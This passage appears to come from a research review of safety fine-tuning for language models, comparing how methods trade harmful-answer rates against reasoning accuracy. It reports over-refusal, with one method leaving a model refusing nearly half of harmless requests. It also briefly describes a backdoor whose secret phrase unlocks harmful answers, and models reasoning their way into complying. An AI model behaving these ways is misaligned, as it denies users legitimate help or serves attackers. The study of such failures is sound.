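| Starting model and training | Harmful answers, BeaverTails (%) | Change over all five sets (points) | MATH500 accuracy (%) |
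|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLVR | 26.1 → 28.2 | +2.6 | 64.6 → 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RLVR with GRPO | 62.6 → 52.6 | −8.8 | 63.6 → 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RLVR with REINFORCE++ | 62.6 → 38.0 | −20.4 | 63.6 → 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RLVR on code | 14.3 → 14.9 | +0.6 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RLVR on mathematics | 14.3 → 17.1 | +2.3 | 77.2 → 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, RLVR on mathematics | 9.9 → 15.7 | +4.0 | 81.6 → 82.2 |
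| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.9 → 27.5 | +15.2 | 81.6 → 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, imitation (s1.1) | 9.9 → 50.3 | +34.3 | 81.6 → 91.6 |

The average fall in harmfulness for RLVR comes entirely from the two models made from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered most of the BeaverTails prompts harmfully before training. The other four became more harmful, by 2.4 points on average. The safest starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, went from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent on BeaverTails, a rise of almost four standard errors. The statistical test was only for a rise in the pooled average, so it could not detect rises in some models that were outweighed by falls in others.

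Cho and colleagues also compared algorithms, model sizes and tasks, and called the differences slight. That description fits the average harmfulness scores better than the percentages of harmful answers. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 52.6 per cent of BeaverTails answers were harmful after training with GRPO and 38.0 per cent after training with REINFORCE++, another reinforcement learning algorithm, but the average scores were 2.86 and 2.76. The classifier used to calculate the percentages does not count vague or very short answers as harmful. The REINFORCE++ model also got worse at mathematics, so its lower percentage may partly reflect poorer answers rather than more refusals. Harm rose more at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion, and more for mathematics than for code, but all of these increases were small compared with those from imitation.

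RLVR produced large gains in mathematics only in models that had not been instruction-tuned. In the two instruction-tuned models trained for mathematics, MATH500 accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. These experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether RLVR can add a lot of capability to a model that is already safe.

### Imitation against reinforcement

Three of the models in the table were trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The two trained by imitation, OpenThinker and s1.1, became far more harmful than the one trained by reinforcement (RLVR). They also improved far more on AIME24, where OpenThinker solved 14 more problems than before and s1.1 solved 12 more, compared with one more for the RLVR model. The training data differed too. The comparison is consistent with imitation being worse for safety, but also with larger changes being worse whatever the method.

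In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with imitation at similar performance on a new task, and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier knowledge and skills significantly better. A model forgot more the further training moved it from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. They argue that many policies solve a given task and that reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model, whereas imitation can end up arbitrarily far from it.

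Lambert explains the difference by the direction of the divergence. Imitation minimises KL(π*‖π), where π* is the distribution of the training answers. This divergence averages over the training answers, so the model has to learn even those to which it gives very low probability. Reinforcement minimises KL(π‖π*), where π* is the best policy for the reward. This divergence averages over the model's own answers, so the model can settle on good answers that it already tends to give. Suppose a model solves a problem in its own style 30 per cent of the time and writes in the style of a given trace 0.1 per cent of the time. If it switches to giving only its own correct solutions, it ends up 1.2 nats from where it started. If it switches entirely to the trace's style, it ends up 6.9 nats away.

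The source of the training data may matter more than the algorithm. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), supervised fine-tuning on answers a model produced during GRPO training gave slightly smaller gains than GRPO and only slightly more forgetting. This fits the data-mismatch explanation of the safety tax. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports the same tax from imitating safe answers and favours reinforcement learning for safety training too.

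A model may or may not forget to refuse harmful requests in the same way it forgets other skills. A direct test would train two copies of one safe model, one with each method, until they reached the same accuracy, then count each copy's harmful answers.

### Measuring safety at equal accuracy

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* turns this into a general rule that researchers should choose training settings by accuracy on the task, as a practitioner would, and only then compare safety. Its experiments fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models with LoRA on general instructions, mathematics, science questions and yes-or-no questions. Each run lasted five epochs, and the model was tested on 1,840 harmful prompts after every epoch. Harm generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then declined, while accuracy kept improving, so a study that stopped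 after one epoch would have reported more harm and lower accuracy. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they were before fine-tuning.

Some of the apparent damage was a measurement error. After fine-tuning on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters often answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, and the model's measured harmful-response rate rose from 27.0 to 48.7 per cent. Other judges could instead label incoherent replies safe. The paper recommends reporting perplexity alongside harm to catch replies that are not normal text.

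The choice of test prompts can also reverse a conclusion about safety. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the larger Llama model became safer on harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench but less safe on those drawn from BeaverTails.

The same experiments tested SafeLoRA, which is applied after fine-tuning. It treats the difference in weights between an aligned model and its unaligned base version as the directions that matter for safety. Where a LoRA update differs too much from its projection onto these directions, SafeLoRA replaces it with the projection. The table gives accuracy followed by the harmful-response rate, both in per cent, for the most accurate ordinary LoRA model and for two ways of choosing among the SafeLoRA models.

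| Model and task | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Llama-8B, Science10k | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Qwen-8B, GSM8K | 76.8 / 7.0 | 81.6 / 5.9 | 71.0 / 5.1 |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

With SafeLoRA on GSM8K, choosing the safest Llama model would lower accuracy by 19 points, while choosing the most accurate one would lower it by less than a point and still halve the harm. SafeLoRA improved both measures for Qwen on the same task. On Science10k, it worsened both for Qwen and for the most accurate Llama model. A single figure for SafeLoRA's effect on accuracy would therefore be meaningless without the model, the task and the selection rule.

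### When reasoning data weaken refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless reasoning traces can make a model more harmful even when it adds little capability. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct on 10,000 traces covering mathematics, code and general reasoning. On 300 harmful prompts, the harmful-response rate rose from 10.0 to 20.3 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3 to 25.3 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model. Both rises exceed three standard errors. Scores on GPQA and AIME did not clearly improve.

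The effect did not appear in two runs on the 14-billion-parameter model, in Gemma 3 4B, in Ministral 3 3B, or in the smallest Qwen model when it was trained on a different mathematics set, MetaMathQA. Zhu and colleagues count a case only if safety falls while reasoning holds steady or improves. Gemma, Ministral and the MetaMathQA model all lost reasoning ability, so they could not count regardless of their safety results. Ministral did not become more harmful, and Gemma's safety results were mixed.

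To find the cause, they looked for directions in the models' internal representations. The safety direction runs from the average representation of a compliant reply to that of a refusal, over 520 harmful prompts. The reasoning direction runs from wrong solutions to correct ones. In the middle and later layers, the two directions are slightly opposed, with an average cosine of about −0.13. This corresponds to an angle of 97 degrees, for which Young's theory gives a tax rate of only 0.02, so the angle alone hardly explains a doubling of harm. The reasoning direction may also partly reflect a difference in writing style, because the correct solutions were reference answers and the wrong ones were the model's own.

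Zhu and colleagues also trained probes (simple classifiers) on the representations. After fine-tuning, a probe could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones with 98 per cent accuracy, but a second probe predicted whether the model would refuse no better than always guessing the more common outcome. They conclude that the models still recognise harm but no longer act on it. A model trained on long traces may instead decide whether to refuse later, while it reasons. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes such a process in models that became more compliant after harmless reasoning training. Their reasoning led them to comply by playing down the harm in a request. Adding a small amount of safety reasoning data largely fixed this and preserved reasoning ability.

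The proposed remedy, the safety-direction penalty, adds one term to the fine-tuning loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\gamma\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}\left[(h_\ell-h_{\ell,\mathrm{base}})\cdot\hat S_\ell\right]^2$$

Here h_ℓ is the representation in layer ℓ, Ŝ_ℓ is the safety direction in that layer, M is the set of penalised layers and γ was 0.5. The penalty leaves the model free to change in all other directions. It serves the same purpose as a limit on the distance between weights but restricts far fewer changes. Penalising five layers was enough for the 7-billion-parameter model. Penalising seven layers of the smaller model failed because the shift persisted in later layers, so Zhu and colleagues had to extend the penalty to fourteen.

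With the penalty, harmful-response rates returned to 10.0 and 11.3 per cent. GPQA accuracy ended 3.8 and 2.0 points below the original models, which is within the noise. The only visible gain was on AIME24, where the larger model rose from 10.4 to 15.0 per cent, or between one and two more problems out of 30. Part of the larger model's recovered safety came from writing fewer long chains of thought, where the harmful answers were concentrated. The penalty may have protected safety by keeping the model from learning some of what the traces were meant to teach. The study did not compare the penalty with other defences.

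The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the remedy. Zhu and colleagues correlated each prompt's movement along the safety direction with its increase in harm. They found positive correlations of 0.475 and 0.277, which they read as support for their account. But the safety direction points towards refusal, so a positive correlation would mean that harm increased more for prompts whose representations moved further towards refusal. This contradicts their account unless they subtracted the harm scores in the opposite order.

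### Refusals suppressed rather than lost

If training only suppresses refusals, restoring them should take little effort. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) tests this on reasoning models. Safety prompts alone cut R1-Distill-8B's rate of harmful answers on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from 33 per cent to between 17 and 27 per cent, but also lowered its GSM8K accuracy by 7 to 13 points. Removing the connections that mattered most for reasoning and least for safety sharply reduced harmful answers, whereas removing a random fifth of the network made no difference.

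Their method, SafeReAct, uses this pruned model as a teacher. On harmful prompts, it trains the full model to match the internal representations the pruned model produces when its prompt includes a safety reminder. On reasoning problems, it trains the full model to keep its original representations. Training takes 300 steps with LoRA and needs no written refusals. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Harmful answers, JailbreakBench | GSM8K accuracy | MATH500 accuracy |
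|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | 45 → 1 | 92 → 91 | 83 → 81 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 33 → 0 | 88 → 87 | 81 → 80 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43 → 0 | 93 → 91 | 78 → 76 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 23 → 0 | 94 → 94 | 85 → 84 |

A medical model's rate of harmful answers fell from 66 to 6 per cent, and it lost 3 points on a medical exam. A financial model's rate fell from 47 to 3 per cent. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most two points, but Li and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss refusals worded differently. They also used the JailbreakBench results to choose how much to prune, so the figures for that test are somewhat optimistic. On AdvBench, which they did not use for that choice, harmful answers fell to 1 per cent or less in all four reasoning models.

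No one gave the models example refusals to copy, so the ability to refuse must already have been present in some form. It is less clear that reasoning training had suppressed it. Li and colleagues note that the R1-Distill models did not start from aligned models, so they may never have had reliable refusals to suppress. OpenThinker-7B is better evidence of suppression, because it came from a safety-aligned Qwen model. The ease of recovery also fits the earlier finding by Xie and colleagues that ten examples were enough to restore most refusals.

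### A penalty that tightens with risk

Repair after training leaves a period in which the model is unsafe. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, instead adjust the KL penalty during fine-tuning. For each batch of examples, a risk signal s_t between 0 and 1 sets the weights of the two terms in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_t=(1-\beta_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\beta_t\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \beta_t=\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s_t$$

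If β_min is 0.1 and β_max is 0.9, a batch with a risk of 0.05 gives the penalty a weight of 0.14, and one with a risk of 0.9 gives it a weight of 0.82. The risk signal comes either from a probe on the reference model's representation of the prompt or from a language model that judges answers. Unlike the multiplier in *Safe RLHF*, the weight does not keep rising until the model meets a safety limit, because the developer sets a range for the weight but no acceptable level of harm.

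Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models gave harmful answers to about 97 per cent of test prompts. A fixed constraint kept the rate between 4.3 and 14.0 per cent, and the adaptive penalty kept it between 1.7 and 9.1 per cent. Averaged over five test sets, the harm score was 0.629 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.089 with the fixed constraint and 0.065 with the adaptive penalty. The fixed constraint alone therefore achieved nearly all of the reduction in harm.

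Adapting the penalty helped much more when the data mixed safe and harmful examples. In a backdoor attack, the model learns to refuse harmful requests unless they contain a secret phrase. With that phrase, Llama-3.1-8B answered 91.7 per cent of requests harmfully after ordinary fine-tuning, 21.0 per cent with the fixed constraint and 3.7 per cent with the adaptive penalty. The penalty can also block useful learning. Without the phrase, Qwen2.5-3B answered only 2.7 per cent of requests harmfully after ordinary fine-tuning, because it had learned from the refusals in the data. With the adaptive penalty, it answered 12.7 per cent harmfully. One likely reason is that the probe reads only the prompt, so it still treats a harmful request as risky when a refusal follows.

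The obedience examples from the first experiments on fine-tuning are harder to detect because nothing in them is openly harmful. After training on 100 such examples, Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers to 20.7 per cent of requests when trained with no penalty, 16.5 per cent with the fixed constraint and 15.8 per cent with the adaptive one. Harmless mathematics would probably raise the probe's signal even less. The probe scores the data through a frozen model, so it cannot detect that the model in training is becoming less safe. Detecting this would require testing the current model on harmful prompts during training, which is how the multiplier method measures cost.

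## Experiments on conflicting gradients

Accuracy tests can measure a drop in accuracy only after safety training has caused it. Gradients can predict the drop at each training step, so an algorithm can remove the part of a safety update that would lower accuracy before applying the rest.

### When a safety step costs reasoning

Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss at the current weights θ, and g_r the gradient of the reasoning loss. Each points in the direction in which its loss rises fastest. A safety step with learning rate η moves the weights by −ηg_s, and the reasoning loss changes by

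$$\mathcal{L}_r(\theta-\eta g_s)-\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)=-\eta\,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle+O(\eta^2)$$

For small learning rates, the safety step also improves reasoning if the inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is positive, and makes it worse if the inner product is negative, which is when the gradients conflict. The sign determines the outcome because the remaining term shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

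Suppose the model has two weights, with g_s = (1, −3) and g_r = (0, 2). The inner product is −6. With η = 0.1, a gradient step on the safety loss lowers that loss by about 1 and raises the reasoning loss by about 0.6.

Sun and colleagues derive the same expression for joint training on safety and reasoning. They compare each joint step with a step on reasoning alone, so this per-step tax, unlike their safety tax for the whole run, can be positive even when reasoning improves. This happens when reasoning would have improved more without the safety data.

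### The nearest step that does not oppose reasoning

SAVeR² replaces the safety gradient with the closest vector that doesn't conflict with reasoning:

$$\min_{\tilde g}\;\tfrac12\|\tilde g-g_s\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle\tilde g,g_r\rangle\ge 0$$

This is a small constrained problem with its own multiplier, ν. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives g̃ = g_s + νg_r. Without a conflict, ν is zero and the gradient stays as it is. With a conflict, the corrected gradient must be exactly perpendicular to g_r, which gives

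$$\tilde g=g_s-\frac{\langle g_s,g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

In the example, ν is 6/4 = 1.5 and the corrected gradient is (1, −3) + 1.5 × (0, 2) = (1, 0). The step no longer affects reasoning to first order, but it lowers the safety loss by 0.1 instead of 1. In general, the correction removes a share cos² α of the safety gradient's squared length, where α is the angle between the two gradients. Young's tax rate has the same formula. The share removed is nine tenths in the example and less than 2 per cent at 97 degrees. At 180 degrees the correction removes the whole gradient, so safety training stops.

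Adding the reasoning gradient to the safety gradient with a fixed weight of 1.5 would have produced the same step. Projection therefore resembles ordinary training on mixed data, except that the algorithm recalculates the weight at every step and sets it to zero when the gradients don't conflict.

Sun and colleagues try to keep more of the safety gradient by projecting it against only the gradients of the reasoning problems in each batch that conflict with it least, but this can undo the protection for reasoning. Suppose the reasoning gradient (0, 2) is the average from two problems, with gradients (0, 5) and (0, −1). Only the first conflicts with the safety gradient (1, −3). If the algorithm keeps only the second, it leaves the safety gradient unchanged, and the step raises the average reasoning loss as much as it would without projection. Their proof assumes the full reasoning gradient,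 so it doesn't cover this selection. The printed algorithm also omits the reasoning gradient from the final update, although the text includes it.

Even with the full gradient, the proof leaves a second-order loss. If L limits how quickly the reasoning gradient changes, the total loss of reasoning performance is at most

$$\frac{L}{2}\sum_t\eta_t^2\,\|\tilde g_t+\beta_1 g_{r,t}\|^2$$

where β₁ is the weight on the reasoning gradient in the joint update. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps halves this bound if the gradients stay the same length. Nobody knows L for a large network, so the bound gives no usable number. Recomputing the gradients at every step does help with the problem that Springer and colleagues described, where a harmless first step leads into harmful directions later.

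### What SAVeR² preserved

Sun and colleagues trained three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with GRPO, after a warm-up on 100 safety examples. Safety improved greatly. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of safe answers on WildJailbreak rose from 53.2 to 98.4 per cent. The table gives capability scores (in per cent) before and after training.

| Model | AIME24 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval | MMLU | Average |
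|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 30.0 → 33.3 | 79.8 → 77.8 | 13.3 → 13.9 | 65.2 → 72.0 | 41.4 → 40.0 | 45.94 → 47.39 |
| 7B | 56.7 → 56.7 | 92.8 → 93.1 | 39.8 → 33.7 | 89.6 → 90.2 | 48.6 → 50.4 | 65.50 → 64.82 |
| 14B | 66.7 → 70.0 | 94.0 → 93.2 | 50.0 → 51.2 | 88.4 → 90.2 | 67.7 → 64.6 | 73.35 → 73.84 |

None of the changes in the averages is distinguishable from chance. AIME24 alone adds a standard error of almost three points to the difference between two averages. On LiveCodeBench, the 7B model solves ten fewer problems out of 166, a drop of about one standard error.

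MMLU is much larger and therefore more informative, and the 14B model lost 3.1 points on it. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.63 to 85.29 after the same kind of training. If Sun and colleagues used the whole test, these losses are about five and three standard errors, respectively. They are small, but they contradict the claim that the method eliminates the safety tax. MMLU was the only capability test reported for the 671B model, so its performance in mathematics and programming may have changed by more or less.

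Over-refusal was a much bigger problem. Averaged over three sets of harmless requests, the 7B model refused 4.67 per cent before training and 47.67 per cent afterwards. Adding harmless requests from the FalseReject collection to the training data reduced this to 22.33 per cent, while the average share of safe answers fell from 99.0 to 96.1 per cent. The model still refused 39 per cent of FalseReject's test requests. The projection does not protect against this because it compares the safety gradient only with gradients from reasoning problems.

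The safety scores reported with the 7B capability results match those of the version trained without harmless requests. The model that lost almost no accuracy therefore appears to be one that refuses almost half of the harmless requests in these tests.

In a 7B ablation, MATH500 accuracy was 93.1 per cent with projection and 90.6 without it. LiveCodeBench accuracy was 33.7 per cent with projection and 32.5 without it, a difference of two problems. Both differences are within the noise. The largest effect was on a test of whether the model's reasoning recognises risks, where the score was 78.0 with projection and 68.7 without it. This is unexpected, because projection can only shorten the safety gradient at a given step. The higher score with projection may come from better reasoning in general or from variation between training runs.

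### How often the gradients conflict

The ablation compares test scores, so it does not show how often the projection had a conflict to correct. Counting conflicts alone would be misleading, because two unrelated gradients in a model with 7 billion weights have a negative inner product half the time. Their cosine is typically around 0.00001 in size, so correcting such a conflict changes almost nothing. Small batches can hide real conflicts, because noise in their gradients pushes the measured cosine towards zero. A useful measurement would report both the sign and size of the cosine, with gradients averaged over many prompts.

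The measurements described earlier are less direct, because they compared either weight changes from whole training runs or directions in a model's representations. Neither showed more than slight opposition.

### Updates in directions that general tasks barely use

SAVeR² has to compute reasoning gradients throughout training. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) instead choose the permitted directions once, before training. Their method, NSPO, is a version of GRPO without the KL penalty.

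Most of a language model's layers multiply an input vector by a weight matrix W. NSPO runs the original model on general tasks and collects the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix K. If a safety update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

$$(W+\Delta)K=WK$$

and the layer's outputs on those tasks stay the same. If this holds exactly in every layer, each layer also passes unchanged inputs to the next, so the model's final output on those texts cannot change. Unlike the first-order guarantee, this result holds for updates of any size. It is also stricter, because it rules out updates that would improve performance on those tasks.

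K has one column for every token, so it is too large to handle directly. NSPO instead applies singular value decomposition to the smaller matrix KKᵀ. This gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how large the general inputs are along it. The directions with eigenvalues below 0.0005 form the columns of a matrix Û. NSPO multiplies every safety gradient by ÛÛᵀ, which removes the gradient's components in all other directions.

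Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and its inputs on general tasks are always proportional to (1, 2). Removing the component along (1, 2) from a safety gradient of (3, 1) leaves (2, −1). A step along (2, −1) changes the output on general tasks by 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. The new gradient has half the squared length of the original.

Niu and colleagues prove that a small enough projected step doesn't make the safety objective worse. As with SAVeR², the objective may not improve either. If the safety gradient lies entirely within the directions that general tasks use, the projected gradient is zero.

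### How far the guarantee holds

The eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so NSPO needs a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.0005, the total squared change that an update makes to a layer's outputs on the sampled tokens is at most 0.0005 times the squared size of the update. The error in one layer is therefore small, though it slightly alters the inputs to later layers.

The choice of cutoff brings back the trade-off between safety and capability that the projection was meant to remove. Niu and colleagues found that a lower cutoff preserved capability better but made the model less safe, and a higher one did the reverse. Increasing the sample of general data from 500 examples to as many as 2,000 also improved capability but reduced safety, because it left fewer unused directions. They state their aim in the reversed form, with a limit on lost capability, but the algorithm never measures capability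 during training, so the developer learns how much was lost only afterwards.

The guarantee also covers only the sampled texts and inputs that are combinations of the inputs from those texts. The sample was 1,000 examples of general instructions, GSM8K mathematics and programming problems. Sampling all three preserved capability better than sampling any one alone, which suggests that a skill missing from the sample is less protected.

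The optimiser can also break the guarantee. The proof assumes plain gradient steps, but Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each weight's update separately. Its first step makes all the updates about the same size, turning (2, −1) into (1, −1). The output on general tasks then changes by 1 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1 instead of 0. The same rescaling can make the update from a corrected SAVeR² gradient conflict with reasoning again. Projecting the rescaled update instead of the original gradient would avoid this.

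### NSPO's results

Niu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 11,000 examples, 40 per cent of PKU-SafeRLHF, with Llama Guard 4 scoring the answers. The other methods used the full set. The table shows the average harmful-response rate over seven safety tests and the average score over seven capability tests, both in per cent. DPO-S is DPO trained only on safety labels. BFPO combines helpfulness and safety in one preference objective, and W-DOOR trains on safe answers while unlearning harmful ones.

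| Method | Llama, harmful | Llama, capability | Qwen, harmful | Qwen, capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7 | 43.6 | 10.7 | 58.9 |
| DPO-S | 4.3 | 38.9 | 11.3 | 58.5 |
| Safe RLHF | 20.2 | 29.2 | 17.7 | 44.3 |
| BFPO | 6.7 | 44.2 | 8.0 | 59.1 |
| W-DOOR | 6.3 | 40.8 | 3.8 | 42.5 |
| NSPO | 3.1 | 43.0 | 3.2 | 59.1 |

NSPO made both models safer than any other method did, with little or no loss of average capability. The Llama model's safety improved most on SORRY-Bench, where harmful answers fell from 34.2 to 16.8 per cent. On HarmBench they fell from 7.5 to 0.2 per cent. Its largest capability loss was 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, slightly more than the maximum of 2.67 that Niu and colleagues state. The capability tests do not cover over-refusal.

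Safe RLHF made the Llama model more harmful on all seven safety tests. On HarmBench, the success rate of attacks rose from 7.5 to 41.3 per cent. A safety limit can allow some increase in harm, because training can trade safety for reward when the model starts well within the limit. But capability also fell, which a sensible trade of safety for reward would not cause.

The training recipe is a likelier explanation. Niu and colleagues ran the official Safe RLHF scripts, and Safe RLHF keeps training the model on the original Alpaca examples. On their version of AlpacaEval, the Llama model's win rate against Alpaca-7B fell from 96.2 to 52.6 per cent, which means its answers became about as good as Alpaca-7B's. The result is probably better evidence about imitating a weak model than about multipliers.

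The most relevant baseline for the projection is ordinary GRPO on the same models. Without a KL penalty, GRPO made the models safe but reduced their general ability. With the penalty, it preserved ability but improved safety much less. NSPO did well on both safety and general ability. This suggests that the safety gradient has a useful component in directions that general tasks barely use, so much of the conflict is avoidable. The evidence is weaker if the KL penalty was poorly tuned, and the paper gives two different weights for it, 0.1 and 0.001.

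A training step on the Llama model took 85 seconds with NSPO, compared with 108 for GRPO with the penalty, because NSPO doesn't need to run a reference model. NSPO used slightly more memory.

### When the safety gradient disappears

Projection is useful only if there is a safety gradient to project. GRPO gets none from a group of answers that are equally safe or equally unsafe. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, study how often this happens. (This is a different Chen team from the one that developed the theory of fine-tuning.)

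If a model answers a prompt safely with probability p, a group of G independent answers contains both safe and unsafe ones with probability

$$P_{\text{mix}}=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

If each answer to a prompt has probability p of being safe, the chance that a group of eight answers contains both safe and unsafe ones is 99 per cent at p = 0.5 but only 8 per cent at p = 0.01. The prompts that most often draw unsafe answers therefore provide the least training signal. In a trial with safe-or-unsafe rewards, Chen and colleagues found that half of the groups were entirely unsafe. Sun and colleagues address this problem by training on prompts of moderate difficulty. When they chose prompts at random, training did not converge.

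When the safety signal disappears, other terms in the objective take over. Chen and colleagues include a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards varied answers. If every answer within reach is unsafe, they prove that the best policy is proportional to the reference probabilities raised to the power

$$\alpha=\frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}+\lambda_H}$$

where λ_KL and λ_H are the weights of the penalty and the bonus. They set both to 1, so α is one half. Two unsafe answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 then move to 0.75 and 0.25, and the model becomes more varied without becoming safer. This effect depends on the entropy bonus, which many versions of GRPO leave out. It also depends on there being no safe answer within reach. If the second answer were safe and had a probability of 0.01, the same bonus would raise it to 0.09.

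The Beacon method adds a safe example answer for every harmful prompt, so the model has something to learn from even when all its own answers are unsafe. It also drops a quarter of the answers in each group, keeping the pairs with the largest differences in score. To protect usefulness, it scores answers to harmful prompts on safety alone and answers to harmless prompts on safety, usefulness and honesty. An additional KL penalty, applied only to harmless prompts, keeps the model's behaviour on them close to the original.

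The table compares the percentages for Beacon and ordinary GRPO. The rate of harmful answers is the average over HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, the refusal rate is for harmless XSTest requests, and accuracy is the average over AIME24, GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA.

| Model | Harmful: start / GRPO / Beacon | Harmless refused: GRPO / Beacon | Accuracy: start / GRPO / Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
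| Qwen3-4B | 29.8 / 33.0 / 1.9 | 0.8 / 1.2 | 74.5 / 75.7 / 78.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 / 20.0 / 2.1 | 2.0 / 1.2 | 76.1 / 78.1 / 80.6 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 57.9 / 30.8 / 21.5 | 6.4 / 0.4 | 69.2 / 67.5 / 70.5 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 52.0 / 13.0 / 8.2 | 25.6 / 0.4 | 67.7 / 63.3 / 67.9 |

Beacon made all four models safer than GRPO did without lowering any model's average accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, nearly all of the accuracy gain came from GSM8K and GPQA, while AIME24 and MATH500 changed by less than a point. Supervised training on SafeChain data raised the same model's GSM8K score just as much, so the improvement probably doesn't come from Beacon's treatment of safety and usefulness.

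An ablation on Qwen3-8B tests that treatment. When trained with the safe examples and the selection of answers but without the separate rewards or the additional penalty, the model refused 14.4 per cent of harmless XSTest requests and had an accuracy of 78.9 per cent. Adding both lowered refusals to 1.2 per cent and raised accuracy to 80.6 per cent. Each also reduced refusals on its own, to 7.8 per cent with only the penalty and 6.6 per cent with only the separate rewards.

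However, these ablation figures need checking. The main results define safety error as the average of three harmful-response rates and the XSTest refusal rate. A refusal rate of 14.4 per cent alone would add 3.6 points to that average, but the same model's safety error in the ablation is 2.36.

Beacon separates the rewards and penalties for harmful and harmless prompts, but it then adds them into one objective and makes one update. The gradients from the two kinds of prompt can therefore still oppose each other, and Beacon does not measure or correct this.

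## Observation of released models

Companies train released models for many aims at once and often add filters, so a trade-off seen in laboratory fine-tuning may not appear in the product. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a useful test case despite its age, because *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the model's training in detail and many outsiders have tested the model.

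### How DeepSeek trained R1 for safety

R1's last training stage consisted of 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while refining its reasoning. The reward was a plain sum:

$$R=R_{\text{reasoning}}+R_{\text{general}}+R_{\text{language}}$$

Fixed rules scored mathematics, code and logic. The language term rewarded reasoning that stayed in one language. For general prompts, DeepSeek used two reward models, one trained on 66,000 pairs of answers ranked for helpfulness and one on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness or the safety set, and its answer received only that set's score. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while the safety model also scored the reasoning.

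This objective has no safety limit and no multiplier. Even a fixed weight on the safety score would have had little effect, because it cancels when GRPO standardises the rewards for each prompt. The balance between safety and helpfulness therefore depended mostly on the mix of prompts and the length of training on them. DeepSeek used the general prompts and their reward models only in the last 400 steps, because longer training risked teaching the policy to exploit those models.

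No reasoning or coding score fell during this stage. AIME24 accuracy rose from 78.1 to 79.8 per cent, MATH500 accuracy from 95.4 to 97.3, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 62.1 to 87.6. Accuracy on C-SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese, fell from 66.9 to 63.7 per cent, which could reflect either lost knowledge or new refusals. The results for each stage include no safety test, so although the safety training appears to have avoided a safety tax, they don't show how much safer the model became. The loss of capability may have been small because the stage changed safety little, or because it kept training the model on reasoning problems.

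### DeepSeek's own safety tests

DeepSeek wrote 1,120 risky questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and had GPT-4o sort the answers into safe, unsafe and rejected (a bare refusal or an irrelevant reply). DeepSeek then repeated the test with jailbreak instructions added to the questions. The table gives percentages and includes AIME24 accuracy where *DeepSeek-R1* reports it for the same model.

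| Model | AIME24 | Unsafe, plain | Rejected, plain | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| o1 | 79.2 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
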